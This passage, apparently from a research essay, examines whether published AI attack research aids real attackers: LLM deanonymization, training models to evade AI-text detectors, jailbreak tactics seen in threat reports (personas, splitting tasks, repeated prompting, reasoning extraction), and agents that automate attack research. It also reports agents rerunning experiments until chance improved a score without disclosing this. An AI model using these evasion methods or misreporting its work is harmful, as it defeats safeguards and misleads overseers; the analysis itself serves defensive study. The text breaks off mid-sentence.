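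The two studies are compatible, because one classifies papers by their stated task and the other traces them to patents. They suggest that a journal could not prevent this kind of repurposing by screening out surveillance papers. Such screening would catch face-recognition work but miss the general methods, which appeared in roughly half of computer-vision papers in 2019. Both studies cover a period when people did the repurposing. A research agent could speed it up by adapting a method to new cameras or data, but neither study provides evidence of that.

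### Identifying people behind pseudonyms

Language models have had a more direct effect on another form of surveillance, identifying the people behind pseudonymous accounts. In a well-known earlier attack, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings from Netflix to named profiles on the film site IMDb. Such attacks used to need either structured data, like a table of ratings, or many hours of a skilled investigator's time, so most people who posted under a pseudonym were safe.

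Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online posts, as an investigator would. To avoid investigating real pseudonymous users, they took 338 users of the programmers' forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and had a language model remove the names, handles and other direct identifiers. The agent received a summary of each person's posts and searched the web for a match.

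It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so it was right about 90% of the time when it gave a name. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying very hard to hide, so the agent would probably identify fewer of those who are. Lermen and colleagues argue that it should name the wrong person about as often for other users. If so, its answers would become less trustworthy as the targets became more careful. For example, if it still named the wrong person for 7% of targets but the right person for only 7%, half of its answers would be wrong, which could endanger the people it wrongly named.

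Lermen and colleagues used published research material to test the agent on real pseudonymous data. Anthropic had released partly redacted transcripts of 125 interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine correct, although they could not fully verify this. Another researcher had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists in the same collection by matching their descriptions of projects to published papers. That researcher split the job into innocent-looking tasks to get past the model's safeguards, which was not necessary with the newer agent. Because research literature records who worked on what, it can expose people even when an attacker has no interest in its methods.

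Lermen and colleagues also built a more controlled system, based on the design of the Netflix attack. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each person's posts and extracts clues, such as interests, writing style and details about their life.
2. The system converts the clues into lists of numbers and searches for the profiles with the most similar lists.
3. A language model compares the best candidates and picks the likeliest match.
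4. The system estimates its confidence and gives no answer if this is too low.

They set this system to be right in 99% of the answers it gave, and had it match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. It matched 45.1% of the accounts, while an adaptation of the older method matched 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the third step, without which the system matched 4.4%. On a harder task, linking the same users' activity across different Reddit film communities, it matched only 2.8% at the same accuracy, and the older method matched none.

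Lermen and colleagues took the four-step structure from Narayanan and Shmatikov and used language models to do each step better. Their web-searching agent had no instructions based on the older attack. They say the ability to identify people "comes for free" with a capable model, since they only gave the agent a summary and asked who the person was. They withheld the agent, its exact instructions and the settings of its tools. This may slow down someone trying to copy the attack, but less than if the attack depended on an unusual method.

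### Training a model against a detector

Anyone who uses AI to spread disinformation or write fake reviews has a reason to hide that a machine wrote the text. Detectors are designed to reveal this, typically by giving a passage a score, such as the probability that a machine wrote it. Developers publish detectors so that moderators and teachers can use them and other researchers can test them.

Someone could also use a score of this kind to train a model to evade detection. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score is high when a detector classifies a text as human-written, the model learns to produce text that fools the detector. The person training it doesn't need to know how the detector works. This resembles the autoresearch loop, except that training changes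 the model's parameters and no agent has to think of improvements.

The same reasoning applies to images. Generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, are trained to fool a detector that improves alongside them, and a public detector that never changes is easier to fool.

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, used this approach to train a small open-weight Qwen model to rewrite AI-generated text. Their score for each rewrite was

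R = α(1 − p) + βs

where p is the average probability, according to two detectors, that a machine wrote the text, and s measures how close its meaning is to the original's. The weights α and β set the balance between evasion and accuracy. Ranganath and Ramesh made α much larger, so the model learned mainly to evade.

They then tested the model on 14,656 AI-written passages, using the two detectors from its training and two it had not trained against. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. The table shows how much of the AI text each one caught:

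| Detector | Used in training? | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | Trained model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The 2.4% average detection rate implies that 97.6% of the rewrites evaded detection, but 55% of the original texts would have done so without rewriting. Three of the four detectors were already weak. RoBERTa, for example, was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The result for MAGE is more impressive, because it caught most of the original texts and was not used to train the rewriter. Keeping a detector private may therefore give little protection if public detectors respond to similar features of the text.

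The rewrites lost a good deal of quality. They averaged 0.32 on an automated test of whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases. GPT-5-nano, acting as a judge, rated their writing quality 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the paraphrases. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a similar project that trained a model against a stand-in detector from an earlier contest. The paper also reports that a model can evade detection by simplifying its language instead of writing more like a person.

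In StealthRL, people again read the research, rather than the model. Ranganath and Ramesh chose the detectors and designed the score, and the model they trained only received feedback on its attempts. The published detectors still helped, because the researchers could run as many trials as they liked in private. A company that sells access to a detector can charge for each trial, limit the number of trials and watch for suspicious patterns. But their method used only the detectors' scores, so it could also work on a commercial detector that shows its scores to customers. They have released their code and the trained model, so later users don't need the expertise or have to do the training themselves.

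### Evading detectors without training against them

Withholding detectors would not prevent evasion. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model continued a text from its first sentence, and two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, estimated the probability that a human wrote the continuation. When a human had written the first sentence, the average probabilities were 96.7% and 98.8% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, and 30.3% and 17.1% for the assistant version.

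The detectors seem to respond largely to habits that models pick up during assistant training. Xu and colleagues used this to build a rewriting system without training against any detector. They had GPT-5-nano paraphrase human passages, then trained base models to turn the 11,757 paraphrases back into the originals. Repeatedly rewriting a text with one of these models makes it look more human, but its meaning gradually drifts.

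On the two commercial detectors, this system balanced evasion and preserving meaning better than any other method Xu and colleagues tried, including StealthRL. StealthRL was trained against public research detectors, so the comparison suggests that what it learned is less useful against commercial products. Training and running the models for the whole project took about 300 GPU hours. The researchers have released their code, data and trained components.

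Published advice for human readers can also help a model evade detection. Wikipedia's volunteers maintain a guide to the signs of AI writing, such as inflated claims of importance and a promotional tone. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) reports that a plugin for Claude Code uses the guide as a list of things to avoid. The plugin's instructions, from Siqi Chen's *Humanizer*, now also come installed by default with another agent, Hermes.

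Here a model does apply the defenders' text, although a person found the guide and turned it into instructions. No training is necessary, and turning a list of warning signs into rules takes little skill. Neither source measures whether the plugin fools detectors or experienced Wikipedia editors. Text with none of the listed signs can still have the statistical patterns that detection software uses.

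An easier option is to buy a commercial "humanizer", a service that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) examined 11 of these services in *Humanized but Still True?*. Averaged over seven commercial detectors, the estimated probability that a human wrote the text ranged from 13% for the least effective service to 96% for the most effective.

Each service also altered or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changed quotations were only sample phrases, but even excluding quotations, 10 of the 11 services changed a number or name in at least a fifth of documents. Someone spreading disinformation might not care about such mistakes as long as the story remained believable, though they would matter to a student or a company.

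### How defenders respond

Developers can train a detector on the output of an evasion method. *MASH* (2026) introduces an evasion method of the same name and reports training a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts rewritten by the method. The method's success against this detector fell to nearly zero in most subject areas. Publishing an evasion method can thus help defenders, who can use it to generate as many training examples as they need.

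That result shows that a detector can learn to recognise a known method. An attacker who can query the improved detector could then mount an adaptive attack by training against it. Ranganath and Ramesh doubt that defenders can keep up by retraining alone, because a text can be rephrased in so many ways. RADAR's developers had trained their detector against a rewriting model, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it caught only 5% of rewritten texts while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones.

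Evading detectors isn't always easy, however. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small Qwen model that hadn't been trained to evade detectors rewrote text from ChatGPT. A light rewrite made the text easier to detect, because Qwen added its own patterns to ChatGPT's. A second, heavier rewrite hid some signs of AI writing but not all. On one of the two datasets, every detector still had at least an 86% chance of scoring a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one.

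Newer general-purpose models may also make better detectors. Wang and colleagues tested one called Jev, which chooses between options and gives each a probability, by asking it whether a human or an AI had written a text. They used 92 passages by US federal agencies and AI versions of the same passages, so that differences in subject could not reveal the answer. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the human passages, Jev caught 57% of the texts that an open-weight humanizer had rewritten, while four specialised detectors caught between 5% and 20%.

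Wang and colleagues chose these settings using the same human passages they tested on, so Jev might do worse on new material. Anyone who can query Jev could also use its probabilities as a score for training a model to evade it. A more immediate problem is that Jev can mistake human writing for AI writing. Without the adjustment, a 50% probability cutoff would have wrongly flagged 24% of the human passages.

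With watermarking, the developer makes the model leave a hidden statistical pattern in its output, and a matching detector looks for that pattern instead of a machine's style. Ranganath and Ramesh did not test watermarks but think they may resist paraphrasing better than style-based detection does. Watermarks work only if the developer controls how the model generates text, so someone with an open-weight model could generate text without one.

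## What attackers have been seen to do

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that companies therefore give little priority to the attacks academics study. The gradients in the title are the calculations used in white-box attacks such as GCG.

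Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

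The sample would not have included a page that fooled the detector completely, so it could have missed a sophisticated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

The evidence on whether attackers use gradients has barely changed since then. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used them to get past an intrusion detector, though it relies on earlier work for this claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of using gradients.

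Criminals now attack language models, which they can do in plain words. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used prompt injection on an AI vendor's automated testing system. This gave the criminal the vendor's access keys for several companies' models. The criminal then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that another group hid text in its malicious code to make AI security scanners skip it. Researchers have studied prompt injection heavily, but neither source shows that these attackers learned it from a paper.

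### Surveillance systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish reports on people who misuse their models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its largest surveillance case concerns Mali. A single consultant, probably based in the capital, used Claude to build a monitoring platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise someone's voice across different SIM cards, and a language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers.

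Claude did most of the engineering for the platform, which went into use. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the platform because it runs on local models.

Two units that Anthropic links to Iranian security agencies also used Claude to develop software. One built a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times tool and used it to harvest people's identities from social networks. The other had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but often helped write the surveillance software.

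OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation, seemingly from China, whose operators used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American company.

In the Malian and Iranian cases, Claude mostly did programming work. Voice recognition draws on decades of AI research, but Anthropic does not report that anyone gave Claude a paper on it. The Malian platform also depended on access to the phone networks, which nobody could get from a research paper.

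### Influence operations

Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale. A rating of 1 means that the content stayed within one community on one platform, and the highest rating is 6. These are five of its cases:

| Who ran the operation | What Claude supplied | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and scoring of employees | 4 |
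| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news stories in Bengali | 3 |
| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company | Voter targeting in Malaysia and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

The first operation reached the most people because it already had a radio station. An investigation that Anthropic cites found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The French network published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Claude made content easy to produce but did not give its users an audience. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, likewise reports no breakthrough in influence operations from the attempts Google observed.

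The operators in the Central African Republic and Kenya told Claude to make their text look human. Anthropic does not mention them using anything like the rewriting models that researchers have trained to evade detectors.

Laboratory studies suggest that AI persuades best in conversation. According to Mitchell, Google had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign by September 2026. Anthropic describes an attempt that comes close. People it links to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. It is unknown whether these conversations changed anyone's mind.

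Fraudsters already use AI to deceive people in conversation at scale, even if propagandists have done little of this. A Chinese company ran more than 4,700 Claude personas on its dating apps, and they talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

### Getting past refusals

Attackers mostly get around a model's refusals with simple jailbreaks. Google saw a hacking group tell Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert so it would help find flaws in routers and other devices. PROMPTSPY, an Android spying program, also contains a prompt that gives Gemini a harmless persona. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* mentions attackers who posed as students in hacking competitions.

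Others divide the work into pieces that look innocent. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the job over smaller sessions. Sometimes asking again is enough. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but complied after further prompting and named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

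Researchers have published versions of these tricks, including splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, which Mao and colleagues' system also found. But anyone could think of them or learn them on a forum, so their use is weak evidence that attackers read jailbreak papers. Google says that attackers have made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of the strongest models.

The most systematic attempt came from an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory that wanted the full text of Claude's reasoning to train its own model. Claude normally shows users only a summary. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. This resembles the automated searches in the research literature, and people seem unlikely to have written so many variations by hand. Anthropic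 does not say whether a model wrote them or whether any came from published work.

### Altered and locally run models

Neither Anthropic's September report nor Google's May report identifies an attacker who used one of the thousands of models without refusals on Hugging Face, though such models seem an obvious choice for criminals. The best evidence of demand for them is still 10a Labs' count of applications built on them.

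When a model refuses a request, attackers can also switch to an ordinary model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. If Claude would refuse a biology request, the platform's developers sent it to a more permissive model, and they wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

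Some attackers also run models on their own machines. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected it to a model on an internal network. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, a summary of Google's November 2025 findings, describes malware that uses Gemini and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to generate code during an attack. These cases show that attackers can use local models, but they don't show that attackers needed to remove the models' refusals first.

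### How far the evidence goes

The worry about published research depends on more than attackers using AI. They would have to use findings or methods from AI research, and a model would have to help them rebuild or improve on those methods. The evidence gets weaker at each step:

| What a case must show | What the companies' reports contain |
|---|---|
| An attacker used AI | Many cases |
| An attacker used published AI research | Several plausible cases, none traced to a particular paper |
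| An attacker used a model to reproduce or extend that research | No clear case |

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to make malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

The strongest evidence for the second step involves published code. Attackers have little reason to build an agent from a paper if they can download a working one. Two of the attackers in Anthropic's report used freely available systems such as PentAGI, which direct AI agents to break into computers. Google describes a suspected Chinese group that used two similar tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company.

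AI companies also report attempts to copy their models' abilities through distillation, a standard method of training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and attributes to it more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Google (2026) reports frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models' abilities. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind its claims.

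Neither Anthropic's September report nor Google's May report describes a clear case of the third step, in which an attacker gives a model an AI paper, or a collection of published AI attacks, and gets back a working or improved version.

A few cases would count under a looser standard. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software. A team of Russian freelancers used Claude Code to develop software for attack drones, and trained an image classifier to distinguish enemy from friendly targets. Both projects used well-known machine-learning methods for purposes that Anthropic prohibits. But SenseTime employs AI engineers who could presumably have written the software themselves, and nothing in the report suggests that either group needed a model to understand a publication.

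Attackers already use models in this way with research on ordinary software security. According to Google, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google says the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Other attackers experimented with a public add-on for Claude Code that draws on more than 85,000 vulnerability reports from 2010 to 2016. Chinese-speaking hackers had Claude work in a loop, forming theories about new flaws, writing exploits and revising them until they worked. One such loop found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month.

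These attackers could apply the same approach to AI papers. If they haven't, it may be because a flaw in a widely used router is worth more to them than a better jailbreak.

### What the companies cannot see

The absence of a clear case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Each AI company sees only what happens on its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If an attacker uses one company's model to explain a paper and another's to write the code, neither company sees the whole project. Companies also can't see what an attacker does with an open-weight model run privately.

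Much of what attackers do can stay hidden from a company, even on its own service. The platform for life scientists reached Claude through a service that did not retain its data. Other attackers used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Misuse of an AI paper would also be hard to recognise, because an attacker who asks an agent to write the code for a published jailbreak makes much the same request as a safety researcher. The agents in *Claudini* ran on ordinary subscriptions, and little in their instructions would have distinguished the project from a criminal one.

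The lack of public reports does little to rule out such attacks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose companies discover and publish one in ten cases, each independently of the others. If ten attackers had built tools from AI papers, there would be a 35% chance that the public had heard of none of them. For thirty attackers, the chance would be 4%. But if companies publish only one case in a hundred, the chance for thirty attackers would be 74%. These rates are invented, and the real one is unknown.

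The lack of public examples is still some evidence that criminals are not widely using commercial AI services to misuse safety papers. If they were, at least one case would probably have become public by now. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, and a criminal who used a safety paper in an attack would be a natural choice.

### Why simple methods are often enough

Attackers may also have little need for AI research. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest, entrants tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible and without access to its inner workings. The teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field.

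Anthropic recently reported that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and flaws in outdated software, and AI let them work faster and attack more victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found attackers adding AI to their existing methods. Attackers who can get past a model's refusals with a persona or a rephrased request have little use for a paper on a better jailbreak.

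This argument depends on how much attacks cost, however, and research agents change that. In 2022, a sophisticated attack required an expert's time, but systems such as Jailbreak Foundry and AutoRISE now do much of that work quickly and cheaply. A method that was once too expensive to use could become the cheapest available, especially if developers make their models resistant to simple tricks.

So far, attackers who met stronger safeguards have tended to look for a less protected model. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the model's safeguards interfered. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Attackers can keep avoiding stronger safeguards only while a less protected model is good enough for their purpose.

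## Whether attack research by AI feeds on itself

Published AI research has played little visible part in real attacks so far. That could change quickly if attack research by AI agents feeds on itself, so that each improved attack makes the next one easier to find. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. Papers about attacks supply methods that an agent can use.
2. Agents can improve on those methods.
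3. The improved methods reach later agents, because people publish them or because they end up in training data.
4. Later agents find better attacks as a result.
5. Developers repair weaknesses more slowly than agents find new ways to exploit them.

The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good, at least for attacks that a program can score. Jailbreak Foundry's agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, and the best agents in Claudini did better on average than any of the older methods they started from. The other premises are more doubtful, and they depend on how gains pass from one agent to the next. This could happen in three ways, each of which forms its own cycle:

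- In the cycle through the literature, people publish an attack that an agent found, and another agent reads it.
- In the cycle through training data, a developer trains a new model on text that describes the attack, so the model knows about it without looking it up.
- In the cycle through AI research, agents help developers build better models, and those models make better agents for every purpose, including attacks.

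The cycle through AI research doesn't need any attack papers at all, so withholding them would not stop it.

### The cycle through the literature

The Claudini experiments contained a small version of this cycle, because the agent, Claude, could draw on every method it had already written. In the run on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Claude's first version had a loss of 5.2, which was worse than the best older method. A later version reached 0.54 after tuning. Claude then merged it with another of its own versions, whose loss had never fallen below 9.1, and tuned the result until the loss fell to 0.12. Its best attack therefore drew on its own earlier work as well as the literature.

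Claude then wrote 42 more versions, none of which set a new record. The agent may have run out of ideas, but the loss was also already so close to zero that it could hardly improve on this measure. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Claude's main idea, which Kimi also reached, is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. If different agents keep finding the same attack, adding their results to the literature will help later agents less than one would expect from the number of papers.

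The cycle is harder to see between papers. In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues describe their work as extending the findings of Carlini and colleagues in *AutoAdvExBench*. *Agent Hacks Agents*, by Mao and colleagues, cites *Claudini* for the kind of autoresearch loop it uses. But the later projects did not reuse the earlier attacks. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* altered images, those in *Claudini* wrote programs that search for suffixes, and those in *Agent Hacks Agents* looked for reasons why programming agents take harmful actions.

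The papers mostly passed on a way of doing research, part of which came from outside the field. Both later papers credit Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which an agent repeatedly revised the code for training a small language model. A paper unrelated to attacks can therefore speed up attack research by showing how to organise the work.

Jailbreak Foundry and Paper2Skill are more closely related, since both turn jailbreak papers into tests. Wu and colleagues call Jailbreak Foundry the closest work to their own. However, both systems reproduce existing attacks, which makes the literature easier to use but doesn't give the next agent a stronger attack to start from.

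In both of these chains, people read the earlier paper, picked a new question, designed the system and decided to publish. Agents can do some of this. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and produced five finished papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low. The kind of research the agent did also varied with the one or two sentences that people had written to set the area.

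*Into the Unknown* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents could keep a literature going by themselves. Nine agents each received science papers and directions for follow-up work that the scientists had not published, and each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. If agents published papers like these about attacks, later agents would have to spend much of their effort checking which ones were true.

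But the cycle doesn't have to be fully automatic to matter. Panfilov and colleagues checked their agents' attacks and released them all, so someone could now add those attacks to the library and start a new run. Claude did far better with 33 older attacks than with one, but people had devised all 33. Nobody seems to have measured how much agent-made attacks add. A researcher could do so by giving one agent the 33 older attacks and another the same attacks plus Claude's, then comparing how both do on a new target.

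### The cycle through training data

There is no direct test of whether models attack better after training on papers about attacks. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match SDPO, a technique published in January 2026 that has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, had to devise a training method that beat a strong older one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

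Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper's full text.

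Training on a paper can therefore help a later model, but knowing about a method isn't enough to make it work. This is probably less of an obstacle for jailbreaks, which are quick to test, than for SDPO, which changes how a model learns and so requires a training run for each test.

This cycle is also slow. The SDPO paper took up to nine months to reach a released model, whereas an agent with web search can read a paper on the day it appears. Developers may have blocked a particular jailbreak by the time a new model has learned about it. General techniques for finding attacks should stay useful longer, and a model that has learned them makes them available to everyone who uses it, including people who would never have looked for the paper.

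### The cycle through AI research

The main evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems and companies, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

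Part of that estimate comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The company evidently expects its rivals to build on what they read, and the cycle through the literature depends on the same assumption.

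The 80% figure is already in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra computing power is counted separately. If he is right, the cycle depends partly on how fast companies can get more hardware.

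Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a larger effect from METR's estimate. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capabilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it, so if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress by improving only the algorithms, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If it matters as much as their labour, AI must have multiplied the value of their labour by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or by four to nine.

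Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since better models would further speed up researchers. But if each improvement takes more work than the last, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace, which counts against her conclusion.

None of this shows that AI systems already improve themselves without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon. Experiments with unsupervised agents also suggest that AI systems still depend on people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central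 questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including fixing broken equipment and running hundreds of experiments, but the researchers running the study rejected both papers. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. All the models involved now have successors.

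These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. An agent that does the engineering well can save a human researcher a lot of time, even if it can't choose a good question or tell when to abandon a bad approach. An attacker who already knows which model to target and what would count as success could benefit in the same way.

Better general models seem to make better attackers. In AutoAdvExBench, Claude Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 may also have learned from newer attack papers during training, so its general ability may not explain all of the improvement.

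### Why attacks may improve sooner than other research

Panfilov and colleagues observe that attack research suits agents because they can improve an attack step by step against a score. An agent working this way doesn't have to judge whether the question was worth asking or whether a reader would find the result interesting. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' work failed at these judgments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurements of agents on scored research. It tested 24 human experts and 20 models on eight machine-learning tasks. The experts and models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. The best expert attempt at each task served as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less computing time to reach the same score, by an average factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval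 1.15 to 4.37).

This efficiency in reaching a given result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If attack research follows the same pattern, agents will need few experiments to develop known kinds of attack before they can develop much stronger ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI had submitted. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Of the human solutions, 72% combined published components and 20% followed an existing recipe. The lack of invention may therefore be due as much to the tasks being short and scored as to the limits of AI. In the Claudini results, too, recombining published attacks was enough to outperform them.

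Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks to see how much it mattered. The efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or slightly more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Both models usually responded by building their own tests. An attacker's agent could do the same, for example by practising on an open-weight filter before trying a commercial one.

Researchers often publish a way to score attacks as well. A benchmark that measures how well models resist attacks consists of harmful requests and a way to judge the answers, and an agent can use both to develop new attacks. Panfilov and colleagues suggest openly treating some benchmarks as research environments, because agents that try to maximise the score will produce new attack methods. A paper that contains no attack can therefore still help agents develop more of them.

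This advantage has limits. A high score doesn't make an answer useful to a criminal, and a company can cut off an attacker who makes too many attempts. Open-ended research may also gain a score of its own, since a reliable AI reviewer's ratings could be used to train agents to do better research. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study can't show whether they would recognise a good one.

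### Discovery against repair

Whether the cycle leads to more working attacks also depends on how fast developers repair the weaknesses. In a simple model, A is the number of published attacks that still work, r is the rate at which agents and people discover new ones, and d is the rate at which repairs make old ones useless. After one round of discovery and repair, the number is

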